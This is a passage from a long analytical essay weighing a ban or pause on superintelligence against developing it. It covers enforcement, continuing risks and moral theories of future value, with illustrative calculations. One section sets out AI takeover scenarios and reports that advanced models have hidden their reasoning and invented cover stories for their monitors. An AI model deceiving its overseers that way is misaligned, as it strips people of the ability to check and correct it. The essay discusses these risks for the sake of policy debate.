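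A limit on training would deal with the danger earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of a text. A model that gives ten possible words equal probability has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors score lower. A shared perplexity limit would give companies a common stopping point and inspectors a number to check. But perplexity may not track danger closely. Mills names reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, as one of the techniques behind the rapid improvement in AI, and a model can gain abilities that way without getting better at predicting text.

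William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks people should aim for a good intermediate state before they choose a final one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he calls this state viatopia, in which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. A teenager can see the use of a good education before choosing a career, and MacAskill thinks a society can prepare in the same way. It would want material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low levels of catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war, whatever it later decided to do. It would also keep many futures possible and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time.

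MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted the long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe from calamity and then takes its time to work out what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one form that viatopia could take.

MacAskill does not say who would enforce viatopia, and he describes his list of its features as provisional. He also asks whether to accelerate AI for the sake of cures and abundance or slow it down for the sake of wisdom and security, but he does not answer the question in the essay. Viatopia therefore works better as a standard for judging the other options than as a rival to them. A ban could be a way station if people used the time to improve their judgement and were able to lift the ban afterwards. MacAskill wants any such arrangement to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it,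 but that stability would also make mistakes in its design harder to correct.

### Where the uncontrolled path might lead

The best-known fear is a sudden takeover. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) outlines the usual argument, in which an AI goes rogue, becomes extremely powerful and destroys humanity because this suits its goals. It need not hate anyone, just as people have wiped out many species without malice because it was convenient. There might be little warning. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the humans monitoring them.

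Humanity could also lose its influence gradually, without any AI rebelling. Companies might hand decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and firms or governments that insisted on human judgement would fall behind. The AI systems that were best at acquiring resources and making successors would spread, so even if early systems protected human interests, they might be replaced by others that did not. Nobody would ever decide to give up control, and there might be no single machine to switch off. In one variant, a small group of humans stays in command of the machines, but everyone else loses the bargaining power that came from being needed.

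Or people might muddle through, dealing with each problem as it arises and ending up somewhere tolerable or even very good. MacAskill calls this "protopianism", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, and traces it to what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. There is a decent case for it, since nobody who watched the first steam engines pump water out of mines could have planned for aircraft or nuclear weapons, and a detailed plan from that time would probably have done more harm than good. MacAskill grants that protopianism has a lot in its favour. But he objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people who only ever tackle the most urgent one have no way to rank them. Nielsen has considerable faith in human ingenuity without superintelligence, but he points out that defences often depend on institutions, which change more slowly than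 technology.

An estimate of p has to combine the different routes to catastrophe. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a sudden takeover, a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of influence if there is no takeover, and a 5% chance that somebody uses AI to destroy civilisation if neither of those happens. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%, so p is about 23%. That exceeds the 20% cutoff in the running example, although no single risk is above 10%.

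### Three tests for a limited future

A limited future may not be achievable even if it is listed as an option. It is worth checking whether anyone could enforce the limit for as long as it is needed, what other dangers would continue in the meantime, and whether people could end the limit later.

Enforcement and the remaining dangers determine q, while the possibility of leaving adds some of the value of a later launch. Let W be the value of launching superintelligence after safety work, and x the chance that people really can lift the limit when the time comes. If failure is worth zero and would happen before the limit ends, the limited future is worth

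(1 − q)[(1 − x)S + xW].

The next table sets q at 10% and W at 90, the value of a launch that still carries a 10% risk in the running example. It leaves out any loss from the delay itself. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance x that people can leave | Value if S = 80 | Value if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 9 |
| 50% | 76.5 | 45 |
| 100% | 81 | 81 |

Launching today with a 30% risk is worth 70. Someone who sets S at 80 should prefer the limit even if it lasts forever, because life under it is nearly as good as what comes afterwards. Someone who sets S at 10 should accept it only if the chance of getting out is at least 85%. The most important question for people who like the limited future is therefore whether it would survive, while those who think it falls far short have most reason to ask how it would end.

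### Who could enforce a pause, and for how long

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, starting with one that a single company could manage. A developer with a technological lead could use some of it to take extra precautions. If it is six months ahead, it can test its system for almost that long and still launch first. This pause needs no government enforcement agency, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. The competitor might agree to stop too if the danger were clear enough. Without such an agreement, the pause can't outlast the lead, and Bostrom thinks any current lead is only a few months. He also finds it unclear who is ahead.

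A national moratorium could last much longer. A government can imprison people who evade its rules, as Sanders and Casar propose, but it has little power over developers abroad. The work may move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. If the law exempts national security, AI development may shift from civilian companies to the military, which has less democratic oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Bostrom also mentions self-coups, in which leaders in office seize powers they are not supposed to have. A badly designed law could add costs and paperwork while doing nothing about the real risks. In theory it might be better to permit any system that meets a safety standard, but Bostrom doubts that lawmakers could specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

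An international prohibition would deal with foreign developers and military programmes if every country joined and inspectors could verify compliance. However, each country would be tempted to cheat while the others complied, and an accusation of cheating could start a conflict. Bostrom describes a smaller agreement that might be easier to reach. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI as dangerous systems approached, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

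The longer a pause has to last, the better its enforcement has to be, so inspections that are good enough for a short pause could easily be too weak for an open-ended ban. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a covert project succeeds. The chance that at least one succeeds within T years is then 1 − 0.99^T, or about 10% over ten years, 39% over fifty and 63% over a century.

The history of nuclear weapons is somewhat encouraging. According to Nielsen, at least two people drew up plausible designs for a home-made bomb after the American weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted that a very simple one was possible. The obstacle is getting fissile material, which the nuclear powers control fairly well. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. Nielsen thinks people mistake this lull for the end of the danger, and he notes that on at least two occasions a single person prevented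 a full-scale nuclear exchange.

An AI ban might work by controlling advanced chips, much as nuclear agreements control fissile material. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, and Bostrom warns that a pause might hold only until people can build dangerous models on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern them. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would address this by also covering research on algorithms. That part is probably the hardest to enforce, because inspectors would have to monitor what researchers read, write and discuss instead of just counting chips.

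Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or just a campaign for one, could backfire. If campaigners warn of disaster, nobody listens and no disaster comes, people will take the next warning less seriously. A pause that comes too early could have the same effect. Campaigners might also convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and so intensify international competition, or radicalise a few people into violence. AI companies might respond by uniting against the campaign and marginalising researchers who worry about safety. Bostrom allows that even a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by making funding for safety research look like the moderate alternative.

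He attaches no probabilities to these failures, and they can't all be severe at once. A ban too weak to stop secret projects is unlikely to produce a global police state, while one strict enough to stop them would leave few places where the work could continue. Bostrom similarly says that an international ban without tight enforcement risks leaving development to uncooperative states and covert programmes, whereas tight enforcement risks making the ban permanent and leading to tyranny. Anyone estimating q therefore has to say how strict the ban would be, because adding up all fourteen items would combine dangers that belong to different bans.

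People who favour a ban can accept much of the list of backfires and still support it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the discomfort of living at high altitude is no excuse for jumping off a cliff. They think superintelligence built in haste would almost certainly kill everyone, and if p is high enough, even a fragile ban is worth having. In the running example, if p is 90%, the gamble is worth only 10, so a ban worth 80 when it succeeds is better as long as its chance of total failure is below 87.5%. If p is 30%, that chance must be below 12.5%. If p is 15%, the gamble is worth 85 and even a perfect ban loses. The list of backfires should therefore matter most to people whose estimate of p is in the middle.

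This calculation underrates the ban in one respect, because it counts every failure as ruin. If someone evades the ban and builds superintelligence, the world faces the risk the ban was meant to avoid. The odds might be better because of safety research done in the meantime, or worse because the first to succeed was a secret project with nobody checking its work.

### Is standing still safe?

A ban on superintelligence would let most other science continue. This is worrying because of what Bostrom in 2019 called the vulnerable world hypothesis. As Nielsen explains it, there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies so simple, cheap and destructive that discovering them would threaten to end humanity. He thinks it is more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not have wiped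 out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

Experts don't always foresee such dangers. Nielsen gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would take no part in the reaction.

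His examples also cast doubt on whether narrow AI is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on it to speed up medicine, but a biological model that captures enough about how viruses work to design gene therapies will also capture much of what makes viruses dangerous. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model from the Arc Institute, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Nielsen is nearly certain that users could quickly undo this precaution with further training. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt did something similar with an open language model for only a few hundred dollars.

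Obedience does not solve this problem either, since a model that does whatever its user wants is only as safe as the user. Nielsen compares trying to build powerful and reliably aligned AI to trying to make fire-safe matches. Societies control fire mainly by changing the match's surroundings, through building materials, alarms and fire codes, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this. He expects protection against engineered diseases to need the same kind of investment, which markets tend to neglect when the harm falls on third parties or takes a long time to appear.

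Bostrom treats the continuing dangers as a drawback of waiting. A pause would prolong the time in which people could misuse existing AI to make bioweapons, build swarms of autonomous drones or disrupt politics, without the more advanced AI that might have helped to stop them. If the pause also brought a recession, people might come to see the world as a fight over fixed resources. Nielsen draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same hypothesis. His greatest concern about superintelligence is that it would find recipes for ruin ten or a hundred times faster than people do, while defences would not automatically keep pace.

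Whether the vulnerable world hypothesis supports the limit or the gamble therefore depends on how much superintelligence would improve defence. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that research at its present pace carries a 0.1% chance per year of a discovery that ruins civilisation. A century at that pace, without superintelligence, would carry a risk of about 10%. If superintelligence compressed a thousand years of discovery into ten and defences were no better than before, the risk over those ten years would be about 63%. If it also made each discovery ten times less likely to end in ruin, the risk would fall to about 10%, the same as for the century without it. After that the gamble might become the safer option, because a civilisation that had built good defences could be secure, while one that had kept to the limit would still face a small risk every year.

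Ordinary science might also become safer during a long pause. Nielsen notes that surveillance has been an important part of making technology safer in many fields, but it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. He hopes for methods that limit this power by design, such as encryption that would let a company screen an order for synthetic DNA without reading it, or inspections that confirm a claim about a nuclear weapon without revealing how it works. He doubts that anyone yet knows how to build a whole system this way. A society that needed surveillance both to enforce an AI ban and to stop engineered pandemics would have two reasons to accept a powerful state.

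### Getting out again

Bostrom's list includes a future that drifts towards totalitarian control because enforcing the pause required a strong apparatus. Supporters of a ban could reply that people have overthrown many oppressive governments, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. That is a fair reply if the enforcers obey the ban too. But if they keep capable AI for their own police and censors, they will need far less cooperation from the public than past dictators did, and overthrowing them could become practically impossible.

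A pause could also become permanent without anyone seizing power. Bostrom compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water. A swimmer who has resolved to go in thinks "not today" at the water's edge, and may think the same on every later visit. People often give far more weight to imminent harms than to distant ones, so the risk of a launch looks worst on the day it is due.

The same thing could happen even if everyone involved were consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and not very old. Each generation would gain by waiting a few decades, and by then another healthy generation would be in charge, with the same reason to wait. Competition would probably prevent this today, because somebody else would launch. A ban enforced by a single international authority would be the strongest kind, but also the easiest to prolong, because the authority would have no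 competitors.

Bostrom expects a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons to be easier to lift than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI, which could stigmatize the idea of superintelligence. Even a pause that ended on time could be dangerous. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during it, developers could use all that progress at once when it ended, and AI might advance much more explosively than it would have without the pause. People would also have had no chance to get used to intermediate systems. Extending the ban to chips and algorithms would leave less progress to release at once, but it would require intrusive enforcement, which makes a permanent pause more likely.

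Yudkowsky and Soares do not want a permanent ban, but their intentions would not bind whoever ran the treaty fifty years later. The Statement on Superintelligence is an improvement because it at least includes conditions for when a later government ought to lift the ban. Legislators could go further and let a ban lapse on a fixed date unless they voted to renew it. Its supporters would then have to make their case again each time, but a deadlocked legislature could end the ban by accident before the safety problem was solved.

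The table applies the tests to each option, with the uncontrolled path for comparison.

| Option | Can anyone enforce it long enough? | What dangers continue? | Can people leave it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended international ban | It needs decades of inspections that cover chips and research | Disease, war, engineered pandemics and misuse of existing AI | There is no set exit, and the ban could easily become permanent |
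| International ban until conditions are met | It needs the same inspections, perhaps for less time | The same as under an open-ended ban | Yes on paper, but much depends on who judges the conditions |
| National moratorium | Yes at home, but not abroad | The same dangers, plus foreign AI and any military AI the law exempts | Yes, by changing the law, unless AI has become politically untouchable |
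| Frontrunner's pause | Yes, but probably only for months | Few beyond those of a slightly later launch | Yes, it ends when a rival catches up |
| Narrow AI only | Doubtful, because somebody has to define "narrow" and police the boundary | Misuse of specialised tools, above all in biology | Yes, by allowing general systems |
| AI that stays subordinate to people | Each developer polices itself, and users may be able to remove safeguards | Misuse by whoever gives the orders | Yes, perhaps too easily, because the developer can rewrite the rules |
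| Powerful models kept inside companies | Only while executives resist the pressure to release them | Models that escape their makers' control, and power in few hands | Yes, by releasing the models |
| Viatopia or the long reflection | Unknown, because nobody has named an enforcer | Very few if it works, since low risk is part of the aim | Yes by design, unless its stability gets in the way |
| Uncontrolled path | There is no limit to enforce | Present dangers until AI reduces them, plus those that AI creates | Only while people can still stop the systems |

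## Valuing a limited future against the best possible one

In the running example, the limited future is worth 80, or 10 to people who think less of it, but these figures were chosen without considering which is more accurate. When catastrophe is worth zero, the acceptable-risk cutoff is 1 − S/V, so it depends only on S/V, the share of a successful superintelligence's value that people could have without it. At a share of 80%, the largest risk worth taking is 20%, and at a share of one in a thousand, it is 99.9%. Moral theories with serious defenders imply shares across that whole range and well beyond it.

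### How much one good planet is worth

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a good test case called Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering the world, animals suffer very little and the Earth is a natural paradise. A ban on AI probably wouldn't achieve all this, so the example makes the limited future look better than we should expect it to be.

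The scale comes from *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays, two of which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. Extinction is worth 0, and the "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1, or 100 in the running example. We value any future in between by comparing it with gambles between those two, as in the lottery method described earlier.

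MacAskill and Assadi report their common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed Common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Taken alone, this intuition implies only that S is above 0.1% of V, which still allows a cutoff of almost 99.9%. Their straw polls point to a much lower cutoff. People generally refuse a 50/50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, which suggests that they value their current lives more than half as much as such a life. MacAskill and Assadi warn that people may refuse simply because they don't want to die.

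Common-sense utopia is worth far less relative to the best possible future if value grows in proportion to resources. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so a happy society around one star would have roughly 1/10^22 of the value of the same society repeated around all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse count 20 billion reachable galaxies, so even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of one that filled them all. The cutoff is then practically 100%, as in the astronomical-waste argument.

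That conclusion depends on an assumption about technology as well as one about value. A ban on superintelligence does not forbid space travel. If people could settle other stars without superintelligence a few thousand years later, the delay would be trivial on a view where value grows with resources. On that view, the limited future is unacceptable only if settling space requires superintelligence or the ban also stops people from leaving.

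The share is also smaller if the best uses of resources are far more valuable than ordinary ones. Suppose some arrangement of matter, perhaps a kind of mind nobody has yet imagined, yields 1,000 times as much value per star as a happy human society. Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.1 out of 100, even if nobody ever leaves the solar system.

### Does value level off?

People who want to resist these conclusions can say that value has an upper bound. In the version that *Beyond Existential Risk* examines, the value of an outcome is

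V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where each v is one individual's wellbeing, and f is a function that always rises but never passes a certain ceiling. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an example. It climbs almost in a straight line at first, then flattens out just below 1.

As an illustration, let one unit be all the wellbeing in Common-sense utopia, and let V be 100 × tanh(total wellbeing). Common-sense utopia is then worth 76, and a future with ten times as much wellbeing is worth almost exactly 100, so the cutoff is about 24%. If V is instead 100 × tanh(total wellbeing/10), Common-sense utopia is worth 10, a vast future is still worth about 100, and the cutoff rises to 90%. The people in Common-sense utopia are exactly as happy in both cases. The cutoff changes only because the curve bends at a different level of total wellbeing, and nobody has a way to measure where it bends.

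Without a ceiling on value, some prize is always large enough to justify accepting a certain and terrible loss for a tiny chance of winning it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and a low enough ceiling prevents it, which is a good reason to want one.

But a ceiling on value causes other problems. It makes the value of helping people today depend on how much wellbeing exists everywhere else, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations, which seems absurd. It may also make little difference. If the universe already contains an enormous amount of wellbeing, humanity can affect only a tiny stretch of the curve, which is practically a straight line. Value then grows in proportion to resources, and Common-sense utopia is again worth only one part in 10^22 of the best possible future.

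A defender can reply that only the difference humanity makes should count towards the ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this view can rank one option above another even when the other gives the universe as a whole a better chance of reaching every level of value. They also ask how the view would combine good and bad. If it applies the curve to each separately, a civilisation that filled 10^22 stars and devoted one part in 10^22 to causing suffering would contain a whole star system of suffering, which could cancel more than half the value of everything else. If it instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the curve, a million galaxies of suffering could exactly offset millions of galaxies of happiness. Adding one Common-sense utopia would then raise the total value from that of extinction to that of a mostly great future.

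They conclude that views on which a near-best future is easy to reach are probably wrong. Their objections weaken the formula much more than the judgement behind it, that a hundred billion free and happy people have most of what anybody could want. Someone can keep that judgement without knowing which formula implies it, much as people knew that torture was wrong before they had a theory of ethics.

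A government unsure which view is right might divide its confidence among them. In an illustration from the same essays, common-sense utopia is worth 0.01 if value has no bounds, 80 if it has a ceiling and a floor, and 80 if it has a ceiling but no floor. With equal confidence in each view, the average is about 53, so the cutoff is 47%.

That average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is implausible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, the discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight in any decision about effects of a fixed size to less than a billionth of what it had been. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer methods that give the unbounded view higher stakes. If the gap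 counts for ten times as much on that view as on each of the others, Common-sense utopia's share falls to about 13% and the cutoff rises to 87%.

### Two clusters or a continuum

Bostrom has suggested that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their article, MacAskill and Assadi call this a dichotomous view of future value. Under their precise version, Dichotomy, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, and no action can move the future anywhere in between.

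If Dichotomy is true, the cutoff for acceptable risk should almost never be 50%. A limited future in the upper cluster, worth 95 for example, leaves so little to gain that a risk above 5% is too high, while one in the lower cluster, worth 5, leaves so little to lose that a risk of 94% is acceptable. The argument about AI would then depend on which cluster a world without superintelligence belongs in.

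Dichotomy is also the main support for maxipok. To show why, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which the decision-maker does nothing useful. If catastrophe is worth zero, the action changes expected value by

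(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain or loss from changing how good the future would be without a catastrophe. Maxipok includes only the first term. If Dichotomy holds, the second is always small, and ignoring it does little harm.

In the earlier world-government example, the government removes a 1% risk of extinction but reduces the future's value by 5%, from 100 to 95. The first term is 0.01 × 100, or +1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The total is −4, because the expected value is 95 with the government and 99 without it. Someone following maxipok would count only the +1 and so choose the government.

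In the running example, the two terms for a permanent ban on superintelligence are +30 and −20 if the gamble carries a 30% risk, and +10 and −20 if the risk is 10%.

One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation above some threshold of decency will keep improving until it is close to ideal. Bostrom thought that many sufficiently good civilisations might do this. If he was right, this supports the case for a limited future, because a free and thoughtful world without superintelligence would also be above the threshold, and S would approach V given enough time.

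MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments because they could change his mind. A more hopeful argument is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so even those with only a weak wish to do good would eventually devote most of their spending to it. But some selfish wishes can never be fully satisfied, such as the wish to collect galaxies or be richer than everyone else, and a moral wish can be misguided, so the money might be spent on endless temples. Present-day billionaires also give away relatively little, about $50 billion a year by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

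A low ceiling on value would also support Dichotomy, because almost every surviving civilisation would come close to the ceiling. Besides the difficulties already described, this defence requires the ceiling to fall in a narrow range, low enough for most futures to reach but high enough that the present world is not already near it.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to it have much value. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this hypothetical best good "valorium". The claim is roughly that other worthwhile uses yield, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources. This claim does not follow from the fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because people can aim for the valuable ones, just as General Motors makes cars even though most ways of arranging metal do not make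 a car.

Human experience gives mixed evidence about how much better the best experiences are than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount, and pleasure may work similarly. Humans are also a poor guide to the limits of pleasure, because we didn't evolve to be happy. Pain is easier to produce than joy because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute but can't gain a comparable amount so quickly.

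MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best is so extreme, but argue that Dichotomy would fail even if it were. Different groups could control different parts of space, and if only 30% of resources went to the best use, the future would be worth about 30. Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because anyone who gives some weight to a two-peaked forecast and some to a smoother one ends up with some probability in the middle. They admit that this last argument is too quick, since the best outcomes might be far more valuable if Dichotomy is true, and the two-peaked forecast would then dominate the average.

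The division of resources is the stronger objection because most human affairs have turned out that way. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, a short essay about AI forecasts, similarly predicts that AI will improve gradually and unevenly and that people and AI systems will trade, so that the future remains a compromise among many parties.

In a reply to the article, a reader defends a weaker form of Dichotomy, arguing that most ways a lock-in could move the future away from the best one would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value. Such lock-ins would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to avoid them. On this view, the world-government case is possible but atypical, since permanent authoritarian control would rarely reduce the future's value by as little as 5%. The reader also points out that Bostrom offered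 maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample can't refute it. Its critics need another rule that leads to better decisions more often.

This is a fair defence of maxipok as a habit of thought. It is less helpful for judging a ban on superintelligence, because people disagree about whether a permanent limit would remove 20% of the future's value or more than 90%. The weaker claim is based on intuition about what most lock-ins would do, and a ban is unusual enough to need its own assessment.

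Maxipok can also be defended without Dichotomy, on the grounds that the effects of anything short of extinction, even a dictatorship, may fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, storing backups and checking that its goals had not changed. Groups that settled distant stars might also be able to hold them against much stronger attackers. MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. And if the effects of everything but extinction did fade, the right rule would be to keep some civilisation of human origin going. Preventing an AI takeover would then matter much less than most people concerned about existential risk believe, because the machines would be such a civilisation even if they killed everyone.

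### Success has an average

If the risky path avoids catastrophe, it could still lead to many futures besides the best feasible one, so V in the cutoff formula has to be the average value of all of them. Comparing a realistic limited future with an ideal superintelligence overvalues the gamble, because the gamble will probably not deliver that ideal.

How far the average future falls short of the best one depends on how rare near-best futures are. MacAskill and Moorhouse think they are very rare, because a civilisation could be rich, free and contented and still get something important badly wrong. It might create huge numbers of digital minds and treat them as property, or give galaxies to whoever reaches them first. It might also fill the universe with bliss when knowledge and friendship matter too, or with achievement when only bliss matters. The victims of such mistakes may not complain,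 because some would never come into existence and companies could design digital workers to enjoy their servitude.

A simple model of a future's value multiplies several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so the average is between 6% and 7% of that. The number of factors is arbitrary and affects the result, since the average product would be 0.25 with two factors. Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile has the same structure.

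People could still hit a narrow target if enough of them aimed at it, and trade would help those who did. If most people wanted a Common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as the universe can hold, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Because of arguments like this, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from less than 1% of what it could be to about 10%. He then settled on 5–10%.

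If the average is 10 and a limited future is worth 8 on the same scale, the correct cutoff is (10 − 8)/10, or 20%, the same as in the running example. Comparing the 8 with a perfect outcome of 100 would wrongly give 92%. Both futures are far from ideal, but only the gap between them matters, and it is small. The 8 must also be an average, since limited futures can be run well or badly.

Even with this correction, the limited future can be the worse choice. If value grows with resources and the limited future stays on one planet, S might be 0.01, and the cutoff is 99.9% even with an average of 10. If the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, the cutoff depends on what share of resources would go to them. Suppose both futures have the same resources and the limited one puts all of them to ordinary use, so that S is 0.1. If 5% of resources would go to the best use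 after success, success is worth about 5.1, and the cutoff is 98%. If only one part in ten thousand would, success is worth about 0.11, and the cutoff falls to 9%.

The average value of the future also has to cover only the worlds that survive, which may be better than the rest. In an example from *Better Futures*, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 if it survives, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.98 × 19 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 1, or about 9.6. Multiplying the overall 80% chance of survival by the simple average of the two futures, 10, gives only 8, the same as the limited future. This understates the gamble because the well-run world is more likely to survive. A government that could tell which world it was in would do better still by gambling in the well-run world and choosing the limited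 future in the badly run one, provided that a badly run world could achieve a limited future worth 8.

MacAskill uses the low average to argue for improving the future as well as protecting it. If the chance of survival is 80% and the average value of the future if we survive is 10, removing all the risk would add 2 points of expected value. Raising the average to 12.5 would add the same amount. He is less sure that anyone knows how to raise it, and calls this the strongest argument against his position.

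AI Impacts argues in a short post that a temporary limit on AI, if possible, might be worthwhile even for people who think the risk of catastrophe is negligible. The first advanced systems will shape the ones that follow, so hurrying means accepting the first future we can reach instead of looking for a better one. This argument does not support a permanent limit, because we would never build the AI needed to reach that better future.

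### Futures worse than nothing

Some futures would be worse than extinction, and there may be no limit to how bad they can get, because it seems always possible to make such a future twice as bad by making it bigger. MacAskill and Assadi describe Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose a decision-maker facing this future could use a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering began or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times worse, the technology is worth using only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. Many people who doubt that ten Common-sense utopias are ten times better than one will find that figure plausible.

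If a view put a floor on how bad a world can be, adding any amount of suffering to a world already near that floor would hardly count. Such a view could approve of vast new suffering for the sake of a few small pleasures.

Without a floor on how bad a future can be, small probabilities of terrible futures can decide the comparison. Suppose V is still 100 and S is still 80, but the gamble carries a 10% risk of extinction, worth 0, and a 0.1% risk of a hell worth −10,000. The gamble is then worth 0.899 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000, or 79.9. Without the risk of hell, it would be worth 90. That 0.1% risk is enough to turn the gamble's 10-point advantage over the limited future into a 0.1-point disadvantage.

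The risk of mass suffering must be counted against the limited future too, since a police state that could never fall might torture people for as long as it lasted. If the limited future carries a 0.05% risk of an equally bad hell, it is worth only about 75, and the gamble is worth more again. The choice depends on how much likelier one path is than the other to end in mass suffering, which is hard to estimate when both probabilities are so small.

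The problem becomes extreme if value has a low ceiling and no floor. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if Common-sense utopia is near the ceiling, the worst use of every reachable star would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of that outcome exceeds one in 10^22, humanity's survival has negative expected value and extinction is better than either path. They present this as an objection to the bounded view. The objection is serious for anyone who defends a limited future because value levels off, since the view that puts S close to V may also imply that nobody should want humanity to survive.

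Such futures could arise because some beings who would prefer death to their lives can't end them. Farmed animals can't, and digital minds might not be able to either. Somebody might also create suffering deliberately, to extort concessions from people who care about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which 1% of all resources go into carrying out such threats. That future loses about two percentage points of its value if suffering and happiness count equally, but it is worse than nothing if suffering counts 100 times as much. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, and he suspects, without much confidence, that pursuing better futures matters more than preventing terrible ones.

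The same essays compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table uses the essays' illustrative values for the three views described earlier, multiplied by 100, and treats dystopia as the worst feasible future.

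| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 0.01 | −100 | 5 | 60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 80 | −100 | 77 | 60 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 80 | −1,000,000 | 77 | −99,930 |

Averaging the rows strongly favours safety, because the last one overwhelms the others. But MacAskill and Moorhouse find that the result depends on how the views are put on a common scale. When they scale each view's values to have the same statistical spread, safety comes out only slightly ahead. When they match the views in pairs, using the goods and bads each pair agrees about, the upside-focused option wins easily. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability, and on how much credence to give each moral view, and still choose differently.

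## Finding the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting

Depending on the moral theory, a limited future is worth anywhere from nearly all of what superintelligence could bring to almost none of it. Economists have a narrower way to get a number, based on the prices people already put on their own safety. Workers want extra pay for dangerous jobs, and governments use figures like these to decide how much a safety rule may cost. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) used this method to ask how large a risk of human extinction would be worth running for the growth that AI might bring.

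### What a year of life is worth

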